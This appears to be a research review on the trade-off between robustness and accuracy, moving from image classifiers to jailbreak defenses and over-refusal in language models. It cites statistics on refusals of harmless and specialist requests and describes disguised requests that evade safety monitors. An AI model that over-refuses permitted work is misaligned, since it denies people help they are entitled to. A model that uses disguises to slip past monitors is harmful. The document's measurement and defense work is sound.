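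If classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by giving each image the label of the class with the closest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than *r* leaves it less than *r* from its own class. The image started at least 2*r* from every other class, so it is still more than *r* from all of them and keeps its label. Natural error and boundary error are therefore both zero.

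This is a good answer to the claim that image classification *must* involve a trade-off at these attack sizes. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires an attacker who can move the weak features by the full distance between the class averages, and Yang and colleagues found that the photographs did not meet this condition. But their evidence comes from finite, clean datasets, and they acknowledge that images outside those datasets may lie closer together.

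Building the ideal classifier would also require knowing where every possible image of a cat or a lorry lies in the space of all images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from data. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of problems that all have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple learning method finds a perfectly accurate classifier for these problems, but finding one that is also robust is harder.

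Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on new ones. It classified 99.84% of the training images correctly when they were unaltered and about 93% under attack, compared with 83.51% and 43.51% of new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, helped a good deal on photographs of house numbers. With one robust training method, it raised standard accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19% and robust accuracy from 51.39% to 55.22%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy, so most of the original gap between the two closed. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and for some methods robust accuracy fell slightly.

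### How too little data can cause a loss

Training a classifier on extra, correctly labelled examples can make it less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens, using a case small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a learner has to estimate how much each unit of two ingredients adds to the price of a product. The first actually adds 1 and the second adds nothing. With no data, the learner estimates 0 for both, because it always picks the smallest values that fit. It then gets one example, a product with one unit of each ingredient and a price of 1, and changes both estimates to 0.5. This improves the first estimate but makes the second, which was correct, wrong. If the amounts in later products vary independently around zero, and the average squared amount of the second ingredient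 is more than three times that of the first, the learner's predictions get worse overall. This happens even though the example was accurate, because it didn't determine how to divide the price between the ingredients, and the learner's equal split was a poor fit for the later products.

More data would fix this, since a few more products would pin down both values. Similarly, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. The extra data doesn't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained classifier labels many new images, and adversarial training uses them along with the original data. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), reports that robust self-training mostly removed the loss in a simple curve-fitting problem, and Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it eliminates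 the loss in linear regression without noise.

On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training, 87.3% with adversarial training and 91.8% with robust self-training, which used 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Robust self-training also raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Its loss of standard accuracy was 3.4 points, compared with 7.9 for adversarial training. The 3.4-point figure slightly understates the loss, because ordinary training can use the extra images too. When it did, it reached 96.4%, so the like-for-like loss was 4.6 points. Much of the original loss therefore came from a shortage of data, but a substantial part remained.

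Adversarial training sometimes improves standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this with small training sets, particularly of handwritten digits, but the benefit disappeared as they added data. This seems to be the reverse of what Raghunathan and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, since concurrent work by Min and colleagues describes simple models in which the loss under weak attacks first grows with more data and then shrinks.

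Training against rotations gave a clearer benefit. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a classifier to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. With robust self-training, standard accuracy reached 95.8%. A plausible reason is that ordinary photographs are often a little tilted or off-centre, so learning to ignore this is useful even without an attack, whereas few ordinary photographs contain the pixel patterns that an attack program computes.

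### Benchmarks and theory up to 2026

These replies suggest that better methods should narrow the gap, and they have narrowed it but not closed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same network design with ordinary training. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for those 90, along with both scores of the most robust classifier on each test. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and the "total change" test limits the combined change to all pixels instead of the change to each one.

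| Test | Average loss of standard accuracy | Most robust classifier, standard | Most robust classifier, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |

Only two robust classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points, and one of them was compared with a related design rather than the same one. The ordinary classifiers' scores also come from different sources and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of robustness. The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Still, after years of work, the loss of accuracy is real and fairly large, and the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier fails on a quarter of images under attack.

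*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) proves more precisely when accuracy and robustness must conflict. If a small change to an input flips a classifier's answer while the correct answer stays the same, the classifier must be wrong either before or after the change. Standard error and robust error therefore add up to at least the share of inputs whose answer can be flipped this way. This makes the trade-off fundamental, but only for problems where no nearly optimal classifier is smooth, so that every accurate classifier has many such inputs. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that commonly used image datasets are not such problems.

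In a result by Nakkiran, accuracy and robustness conflict because the classifiers are too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes, and finds that the most robust boundary stays close to the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most a constant times *ε* if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √*ε* if it has corners. The result requires the balance between the classes to shift steadily across the boundary. It limits how far the boundary moves but does not directly limit how many answers change.

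It also takes a great deal of data. The number of examples that guarantees the result can grow as fast as 1/*ε*^(3*k*), where *k* is the number of features. With *ε* = 0.1 and ten features, that is 10³⁰ examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of features. This worst-case number may be far too high, but it is consistent with the idea that good robust classifiers exist and are hard to learn.

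*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind language models. It proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training lowers their standard accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. However, the networks it studies are heavily simplified and sort points drawn from bell curves instead of writing text.

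### Do the premises hold for language models?

All this work assumes that the attacker makes a small change to the input that doesn't affect the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues state this formally by requiring that each possible label be as probable for the altered input as for the original. Their example for text is replacing words with synonyms.

Only half of this premise holds for jailbreaks. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe in cipher, the right response is still to withhold it, but the change isn't small, since every letter may be different. Meanwhile, some very small changes do alter the right response, as when a request for a mustard recipe becomes a request for a mustard gas recipe. The distance between two requests' wordings is therefore a poor guide to whether they should be treated alike, and there is no obvious way to repeat Yang and colleagues' measurement for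 chat requests. A distance between meanings would be more useful, but to calculate it, a system would already have to recognize what disguised requests mean.

Some disguises, such as odd capitalisation and misspellings, fit the premise quite well. Ordinary users make typing mistakes too, so training a model to ignore them might even help, as it did with rotated photographs.

The image experiments also fix the set of attacks in advance. The defender trains against changes of up to 8/255, and the evaluator tests within the same limit. This is artificial even for images, and Yang and colleagues point out that such changes cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. Nobody can list every jailbreak, so a developer who trains a language model against known attacks may make it less helpful without getting the protection that the theory weighs against that loss. The result could also be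 better than the theory suggests if resistance to known jailbreaks carries over to new ones.

Image classifiers are scored only on the share of labels they get right, and an attacker may alter any image in the test, which is one reason adversarial training can affect accuracy on all of them. In a chat system, only people who want forbidden help have a reason to disguise their requests, and most legitimate requests are about other subjects. The losses of 4 to 14 points in Bunzel's comparison therefore can't be used to estimate the loss for someone asking about taxes. A language model also doesn't have to choose between two labels, since it can give a biologist the safe part of an answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a single accuracy score can hide a large loss for a small class, and average helpfulness can likewise hide a large loss for a small group of users.

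Insufficient training data is probably the explanation that applies best to jailbreak defenses, because it doesn't depend on pixels or on small changes to the input. A safety classifier trained on many dangerous questions about toxins and few harmless ones may misplace the line between them. If so, training it on more harmless questions would recover some of the lost helpfulness without weakening the protection.

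More data can't help when the correct response depends on who is asking. If the hospital biologist and the poisoner send identical requests, no classifier that sees only the text can treat both correctly. Under the second part of Bahmani's theorem, standard error and robust error add up to at least the probability that two independent labels for the same input differ. Suppose one in ten people who send a particular question about venom is a poisoner. Two senders picked at random need different responses 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so the two errors for that question add up to at least 18%, even if nobody disguises their request.

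The proof by Tsipras and colleagues works in a similar way. It limits the attacker to small changes only so that the strong feature survives. The result holds because an attacked example from one class looks just like an honest example from the other. A poisoner who poses as a student is likewise trying to make a request look just like an honest one.

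## Why legitimate requests get blocked when harmful ones are disguised

Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score based only on its text and blocks everything above a threshold. Disguising a harmful request lowers its score, so the developer has to lower the threshold to keep catching it. The lower threshold also blocks more legitimate requests.

### One score and one threshold

Let the scores of legitimate requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let those of harmful requests follow N(5,1). The developer allows the system to miss 5% of harmful requests. On any bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is 5 − 1.645 = 3.355. Only about 0.04% of legitimate requests score higher than that.

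Now attackers find a disguise that lowers every harmful score by *a*. To keep the misses at 5%, the developer has to lower the threshold by *a* as well. The share of legitimate requests blocked becomes

*P(Z > 3.355 − a)*

where *Z* is a random draw from N(0,1).

| Disguise *a* | Mean harmful score | Threshold | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.355 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.355 | 0.93% |
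| 2 | 3 | 1.355 | 8.8% |

The first unit of disguise multiplies false blocks by about 23, and the second multiplies them again by about 9. They rise this fast because the threshold starts in the tail, where there are hardly any legitimate requests, and moves towards the middle, where there are many.

Disguising harmful requests makes the system less helpful to ordinary users only if the developer changes the threshold in response. If the developer left it at 3.355, ordinary users would notice no difference, but the system would miss 26% of harmful requests at *a* = 1 and 64% at *a* = 2.

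Suppose the developer then builds a better classifier, which gives undisguised harmful requests a mean score of 6. A disguise of 1 lowers that mean to 5, so the threshold goes back to 3.355 and false blocks to 0.04%. The developer could instead use part of the improvement to catch more harmful requests. A threshold of 5 − 2.326 = 2.674 misses only 1% of disguised harmful requests and blocks about 0.4% of legitimate ones. Compared with the old system under the same disguise, this one misses a fifth as many harmful requests and blocks less than half as many legitimate ones.

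Even so, stricter classifiers block more legitimate requests. Lowering the new classifier's miss rate from 5% to 1% raises its false block rate from 0.04% to 0.4%. A series of models that become both safer and more helpful therefore doesn't show that hardening has no effect on helpfulness, since each model might have been more helpful still with a higher threshold for blocking.

### How far apart real scores are

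The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is a standard quantity in signal detection theory, where it is written *d′*. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated it for 13 language models from how often they refused:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *H* is the share of unsafe requests refused, *F* is the share of safe requests refused, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations, so *z*(0.95) = 1.645. In the invented model, *d′* is 5 without a disguise and 3 at *a* = 2.

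Ten open-weight models, tested on 850 requests, scored between 0.98 and 3.02. If their scores follow bell curves, the best model would have to refuse about 8.5% of the safe requests to catch 95% of the unsafe ones, and the worst about 75%. These percentages would greatly overestimate refusals of safe requests in everyday use, because the safe requests in the test touch on sensitive subjects or contain alarming words. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.08, but each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests, which is too few to rank them.

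The same experiment tested whether instructions can improve a model's judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth put different system prompts before the same requests, some telling the model to prioritise refusing harmful requests and others to prioritise answering. All 13 models refused more readily under the first kind, but *d′* changed little. This suggests that telling a model to be careful mostly moves it along the trade-off between refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, roughly the average, the change in threshold raises refusals from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. More detailed instructions also led to more refusals without reliably improving *d′*.

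*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) also provides a rough measurement of *a*. Karne had 647 harmful requests each written in three ways, from blunt to indirect, with the same purpose. He measured how strongly an open-weight model, Gemma 4, registered each version as harmful in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Bluntly worded requests that the model refused averaged 4.9 standard deviations, based on the spread among harmless requests, which happens to be close to the invented 5. For the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softer, the softer wording lowered the reading by 3.8.

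That drop is bigger than any in the table, and it came from wording alone, without ciphers or role-play. A threshold on this reading low enough to block 10% of harmless requests would still have let through half of the indirect requests that the model answered. Real readings may not follow bell curves, so the table's percentages don't carry over to them, though the mechanism clearly still applies.

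### Specialists near the threshold

Some legitimate requests look more suspicious than others. Suppose specialists, such as toxicologists, send requests whose scores follow N(1.5,1). At *a* = 1, the threshold of 2.355 is only 0.855 above their mean, and the system blocks about 20% of what they send. If they send 1% of all legitimate requests, the overall rate is

*0.99 × 0.93% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1.1%*

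which is hardly more than the 0.93% for everyone else, so the average again hides the group's loss. At *a* = 2 the threshold drops below the specialists' mean, and the system blocks 56% of their requests.

A better classifier may not help the specialists, either. If it raises the mean harmful score to 6 and leaves the specialists' mean at 1.5, their false-block rate falls from 20% to about 3%. But it might also react more strongly to technical vocabulary, which would raise the specialists' mean by one unit too, to 2.5. They would then be 0.855 below the new threshold, as before, and still lose 20% of their requests. The overall rate would nevertheless fall by almost four fifths, from 1.1% to about 0.24%.

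Real refusal rates vary just as widely with the choice of harmless requests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions containing alarming words. The same models refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. An overall rate should therefore be reported with a separate rate for each group whose work often involves requests near the refusal threshold. These groups also lose the most when a developer deliberately lowers the threshold further, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's safety margin.

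### Mistakes that a better classifier can remove

Some false blocks are unnecessary. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 harmless prompts and looked for cases where a model rejected one version and accepted another with nearly the same meaning. GPT-4o mini rejected about 4% of the prompts and Llama 2 13B about 62%, and both had often accepted something very similar. The researchers used an automatic similarity score to decide what counted as a paraphrase, so a few pairs may differ in meaning. Where the meaning is the same, nothing in the text justified treating the two versions differently, and a model that understood them better would have treated them alike.

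Training on pairs of similar requests can correct much of this. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse to write manipulative political propaganda but still answer ordinary questions about politics. Each pair contained a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject that differed in what the user wanted. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

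Correct and wrongful refusals both fell, but most of the drop in wrongful refusals, from 33% to 4%, came from the model telling the requests apart better rather than becoming more permissive. Its *d′* rose from 1.8 to 2.9. If *d′* had stayed at 1.8, a higher threshold that reduced correct refusals to 87.72% would still have left wrongful refusals at about 25%. The training sets were not perfectly matched in other respects, so the pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

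Another experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues had the opposite result. They trained a model only on harmful political requests and refusals. Unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. If we count every reply that wasn't unsafe as a refusal, *d′* fell from about 2.7 to 2.3. These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different tests, but they suggest that the training made the model safer almost entirely by lowering its threshold for refusing.

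A classifier can get better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones and still wrongly flag many harmless requests of one kind. Karne tried to repair Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, by retraining it, and reset its threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Before retraining, it caught 24% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that the model would have answered. Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised this to 98%, but the classifier then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three styles, that figure fell to about 1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

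However, the classifier now flagged 9.4% of the prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%. These are harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. The 1% limit on ordinary prompts protects neither the people who ask them nor the specialists. Further training on harmless requests that contain words like "kill" cut the rate to 4.8%. The classifier still caught almost as many of the indirect requests, but it got worse at catching harmful requests phrased persuasively.

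All these repairs used information that was already in the text. The removable part of over-refusal is the gap between how often an existing classifier over-refuses and how often the best possible classifier would when reading the same text. Nobody can measure the whole gap without having that best classifier, but every successful repair proves that the gap was at least as large as the reduction it achieved.

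### Requests that no reading can sort

When the hospital biologist and the poisoner send the same words, no classifier can tell them apart (*d′* = 0). So a system that blocks 95% of the poisoners who send those words also blocks 95% of the biologists who do. Better training can only improve the estimate of how many senders are poisoners, which helps the developer decide whether to answer.

This also makes honest wording the best disguise, because a poisoner who copies the biologist's question doesn't have to hide anything in it. The disguise works only when honest people ask for the same information in about the same detail, so the size of the irreducible part depends on how much the two groups' needs overlap. The overlap may be very small for recipes that hardly anyone needs for legitimate work, but it is likely to be large for questions about diagnosis, toxicity or weaknesses in software.

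To do better, a developer needs either information beyond the request's text, such as an identity check, or a model that can give replies between a full answer and a refusal. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested how well 20 models give such replies. They wrote 115 sets of requests in which the task stayed the same but the purpose was benign, unclear or malicious. A grading model scored each reply for helpfulness and harm.

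For requests with an unclear purpose, keeping the answer general was a poor safeguard. The grader judged 58% of high-level answers on the original topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. A general explanation can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. When models instead recast the request as a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the grader judged only 19% of replies unsafe. When a model's replies to the benign and unclear versions of a request were both safe, the reply to the unclear one was only 0.04 less helpful on a scale from 0 to 1.

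So honest users who make dual-use requests need not lose much helpfulness, at least on average. The figures probably make the models look safer than they are, since human graders rated replies to these requests considerably more harmful than the grading model did. Similarly, in the controlled OpenAI experiment described earlier, Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding safe partial answers, instead of training the model to comply or refuse, made replies to requests of unclear purpose safer and made the safe replies more helpful.

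A partial answer is little use to someone who needs the part left out. A biologist who has to know what level in the blood is dangerous gains nothing from an answer to a safer question about first aid. No system that has only the text to go on can eliminate this loss, but much of the inconsistency in how models handle dual-use requests today is avoidable. When Uppaal and colleagues reworded the unclear requests without changing their meaning, 25% of the sets of equivalent wordings got a mixture of safe and unsafe replies. Uncertainty about the sender can't explain that mixture, because only the wording changed.

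### When hardening changes every answer

Blocking affects only requests that score above the threshold, but other kinds of hardening change all of the model's answers. The best-known theoretical result about this concerns steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. A developer might take the average difference between the activations for acceptable and unacceptable replies and add it, scaled by a strength *r*.

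Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved a bound on what this gains and another on what it costs. They measure safety as *B*, the probability of an acceptable reply minus that of an unacceptable one. If *B₀* is its value without steering, then

*B(r) ≥ tanh(kr + arctanh B₀)*

where *k* is a positive constant and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so safety grows roughly in proportion to *r* unless *B₀* starts close to −1. Helpfulness is *P*, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question:

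*P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + m²r²/2)]*

Here *P₀* is the value without steering, and *c* (at most 1) and *m* are constants that depend on the model and the question. For small *r*, the drop in this limit is proportional to *r*². If actual safety and helpfulness follow the two curves, halving the steering strength keeps half of the safety gain and removes three quarters of the helpfulness loss, so gentle steering loses less helpfulness per unit of safety gained than strong steering does.

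The proof assumes that the change in the model's last layer grows in proportion to *r*, and that it favours every acceptable reply over every unacceptable one by some minimum margin. It also assumes that the change acts as random noise on unrelated questions, which is where the square comes from. If two wrong answers are equally likely, and the noise multiplies the weight of one by *eˣ* and the other by *e⁻ˣ*, their combined weight is multiplied by (*eˣ* + *e⁻ˣ*)/2, which is about 1 + *x*²/2 when *x* is small. The terms proportional to *x* cancel, but the *x*²/2 term remains, so the wrong answers become slightly more likely overall and the right one slightly less likely.

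The result does not prove that all steering does harm. In Wolf and colleagues' estimates, *c* was at most 0.5, which puts the limit on helpfulness above *P₀* at *r* = 0. With *c* = 0.5, a model that answers correctly 80% of the time has a limit of 89% before any steering. With their fitted values of *m*, 0.33 to 0.66, the limit drops below *P₀* only once *r* passes roughly 2 to 4, and even then the theorem holds only with high probability.

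The evidence for a loss at smaller strengths is experimental. Wolf and colleagues checked their assumptions on two versions of Llama 2 13B and tested the models on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Performance was best near *r* = 0 and declined along a curve of the predicted shape. At *r* = 2.5, steering turned *B* from negative to positive for the behaviours they studied, with only a moderate loss of correct answers.

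Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, later derived a similar law by another route and tested it on eleven models. In their theory, the error in predicting text rises with the square of the steering strength *r* when *r* is near zero. They assume a model that has fitted its training data perfectly. As with the price of robustness, the starting point is already the best, so no change can reduce the error. Near this minimum, the increase in error is therefore proportional to *r*² rather than *r*.

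No real model meets that condition exactly, but the eleven models came close enough that their prediction error on ordinary web text was lowest near zero steering strength and rose on both sides. The intended trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. At high strengths the error levelled off because the output hardly depended on the prompt. Most of the traits were qualities such as joy or evil, so this is a test of steering in general, not of resistance to jailbreaks.

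Developers have the most control over the assumption about random noise. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, which changes the weights in many small steps, need not add the same noise, so their law doesn't automatically apply to adversarial training. Steering can also avoid much of the noise. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a method that computes a different change for each request and keeps it close to zero for harmless ones. As the strength rose from 0 to 0.4, activations for harmless prompts stayed largely unchanged, while those for malicious prompts moved a long way. This works as long as the two kinds of activation already differ, but Karne's indirect requests had readings much closer to those of harmless ones. A disguise that gets past a classifier might therefore also get past selective steering.

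## How to measure the cost to ordinary users

To estimate the helpfulness cost *C*, an evaluator sends the same requests to one system with and without the hardening and compares the average scores of the replies. The hard parts are choosing the requests and collecting enough of them, because hardening that a company is willing to release usually affects the replies to only a small share of requests.

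### Choosing the users and the baseline

The evaluator first has to decide whose requests count, and should take them from a period before the hardening went live. Suppose users send 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them from biologists, and a new classifier blocks 20 of those 100 and nothing else. The block rate is 0.2%. If half the biologists then stop using the product, the classifier blocks 10 of 9,950 requests and the rate drops to about 0.1%, even though it still blocks a fifth of biologists' requests.

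To keep the two versions otherwise identical, testers also need to give both the same system prompt. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a set of tools for testing models against jailbreaks, points out that a model adversarially trained with one system prompt may look robust and over-cautious with that prompt, but less so with another.

A refusal rate also means little without the rate for the unhardened version. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses 99% of harmless requests written in code. That is a serious problem if the model refuses 10% of the same requests in plain text, but unremarkable if it refuses 95%. When Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers on harmless chemistry questions, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, so only the 3.4% can be attributed to the classifiers. To measure how many refusals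 the model's safety training caused, the company would also have needed to test a version without that training.

### Sampling real requests

The best sample is live traffic. A developer can run a new classifier in a "shadow deployment", which records what the classifier would have blocked without blocking anything. The sample can include all of the traffic. Anthropic tested its second-generation classifiers this way for a month starting December 1, 2025, and they flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

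The flag rate includes correct flags on harmful requests as well as mistakes, so reviewers have to read flagged requests and remove the harmful ones. They should also count only the first flag in each conversation if a real block would have ended the conversation there.

Testing new weights takes more work, because the developer has to generate a second answer to every request. Replaying stored requests works for single questions, but in a long conversation the user's later messages respond to what the old model said, so they may make no sense after the new model's answers. The developer can instead assign users at random to the old or the new model. This exposes some users to the loss of helpfulness, but it also shows what they do after each answer.

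Outside researchers rarely have access to live traffic, so many use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share what they wrote. These are real requests, but from a different group of users. In its second-generation work, Anthropic set the thresholds of three classifier systems so that each system, or its main classifier alone, flagged 0.1% of WildChat. On the company's own traffic, the three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. WildChat therefore overstated the rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, and systems set to the same rate on WildChat differed by up to a factor of two on live traffic.

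A random sample also contains few specialists. If biologists send 1% of requests, a sample of 5,000 includes about 50 of theirs. To measure a reliable rate for such a group, the evaluator should collect extra requests from it, then weight them by the group's actual share of traffic in the overall average. For the chemistry test, Anthropic selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers' added refusal rate was about nine times the rate in a random sample of Claude.ai traffic. Selecting conversations by topic doesn't identify chemists, whose added refusal rate may be even higher if their questions are more technical than average.

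### Adding up one cost

The evaluator should count refusals, fallbacks and changes in the remaining answers separately, then give each a loss. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1. The hardened system refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests, with a loss of 1 each, and sends 4% to a fallback model whose answers are worse by 0.1. The other 95.5% of answers are worse by 0.002 on average. Then

*C = 0.005 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.955 × 0.002 ≈ 0.011*

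This is like losing about one complete answer in 90. Refusals account for a little under half of the loss, and the change in ordinary answers, though too small for any user to notice, accounts for more than a sixth.

The counts are facts about the system, but the losses are partly a matter of judgement. The table changes one loss at a time and keeps the counts fixed.

| Assumption | Refusals | Fallbacks | Other answers | Total *C* |
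|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 | 0.011 |
| Users rephrase and soon get an answer (refusal loss 0.3) | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 | 0.007 |
| Refusals interrupt long tasks (refusal loss 5) | 0.0250 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 | 0.031 |
| The fallback model is much weaker (fallback loss 0.4) | 0.0050 | 0.0160 | 0.0019 | 0.023 |
| Other answers don't change (loss 0) | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0.009 |
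| Other answers are worse by 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.019 |

A refusal's loss can be greater than 1 when it destroys more than the answer was worth, as it did for the researcher whose coding agent stopped overnight. The losses evaluators choose can also change which system ranks higher. If each refusal loses 1, a system that refuses 0.5% of requests and never uses fallbacks has a total loss of 0.005 per request. A system that uses fallbacks for 4% of requests and never refuses has a total of 0.004 if each fallback loses 0.1, but 0.008 if each loses 0.2. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts along with the total, so that readers can apply their own losses.

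Experts can estimate the fallback loss by grading answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. User studies provide some evidence about the cost of refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a study in which people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. But satisfaction is an imperfect measure of that cost, because a politely explained refusal may annoy people less and still leave them without the answer.

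### What the common tests measure

Few published evaluations follow this procedure. Most use standard tests, each of which covers part of the cost.

MMLU's main test has about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It takes little compute to run and has an answer key, so it is a reasonable check on whether changing a model's weights has damaged its general knowledge. It doesn't measure how well the model writes essays or handles long coding tasks, or how often the system refuses users, so a safeguard could block every working toxicologist with little effect on the score.

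Small losses are also hard to detect on this benchmark. If two models each get about 80% right, and the evaluator treats their scores as independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Comparing the models question by question is much more precise. If one is right and the other wrong on only 2% of the questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. Many evaluators have the results for each question but report only the two totals.

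MT-Bench is closer to ordinary use. It has 80 two-part questions on tasks such as writing and reasoning, and a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Eighty questions are far too few to detect a refusal rate of 0.5%. In a related method, a judge compares two models' answers side by side to find the win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. The win rate doesn't show how large each loss is. If ties count as half a win, a hardened model that refuses 1% of requests and ties on the rest has a win rate of 49.5%. It would have the same win rate if it gave slightly worse answers to that 1% instead of refusing.

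Other tests measure over-refusal directly. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,000 automatically generated ones that are likely to make leading models refuse. These tests are good for finding over-refusal and checking whether a fix worked, but they can't be used alone to estimate the overall refusal rate, because the prompts weren't chosen to match what users send. Suppose a model refuses 10% of XSTest prompts. Refusals of similar requests would add 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate if one real request in 1,000 resembles these prompts, and 0.2 points if one in 50 does.

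A good score on one such test may not carry over to another, as the refusal rates on XSTest and FalseReject showed. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes monitors that read a model's internal activations and block requests that look harmful. Monitors that wrongly blocked few requests on one benchmark did less well on legitimate requests that shared topics with harmful ones, and even the reference monitors blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests. According to the paper, such matched sets expose failures but do not estimate how common they are in natural traffic.

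A reasonable evaluation uses several of these tests. Real traffic shows the average effect on users, sets of borderline prompts help find the cause of a problem, and knowledge tests can reveal damage unrelated to refusals.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose a classifier blocks none of 5,000 legitimate requests. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true block rate could still be as high as 0.06%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no blocks is *(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/5,000. Statisticians' "rule of three" generalizes this result: after *n* trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. For a product that handles a million legitimate requests a day, a rate of 0.06% could mean 600 wrongful blocks daily.

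The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact calculation is just as easy. In Niloy and Rahaman (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, three filters each blocked none of ten harmless prompts. A filter that blocks a quarter of harmless prompts would get the same result more than 5% of the time.

Estimating a rate takes more data than ruling out a high one. To get within a fraction *r* of the true rate *p*, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

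*n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)*

requests. For a rate of 0.05% and an error of no more than a tenth of that, *n* is about 770,000. At 0.5% it is 76,000, and at 5% it is 7,300. In each case the evaluator ends up with somewhere near 380 blocked requests, because the precision depends mainly on how many blocks there are to count. This is a strong argument for silent testing on live traffic, where three quarters of a million requests may be easy to get.

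The margin-of-error formula assumes that requests are independent. If one user sends the same blocked question 20 times, those 20 blocks provide little more information than one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by sampling users or whole conversations and calculating the margin of error at that level.

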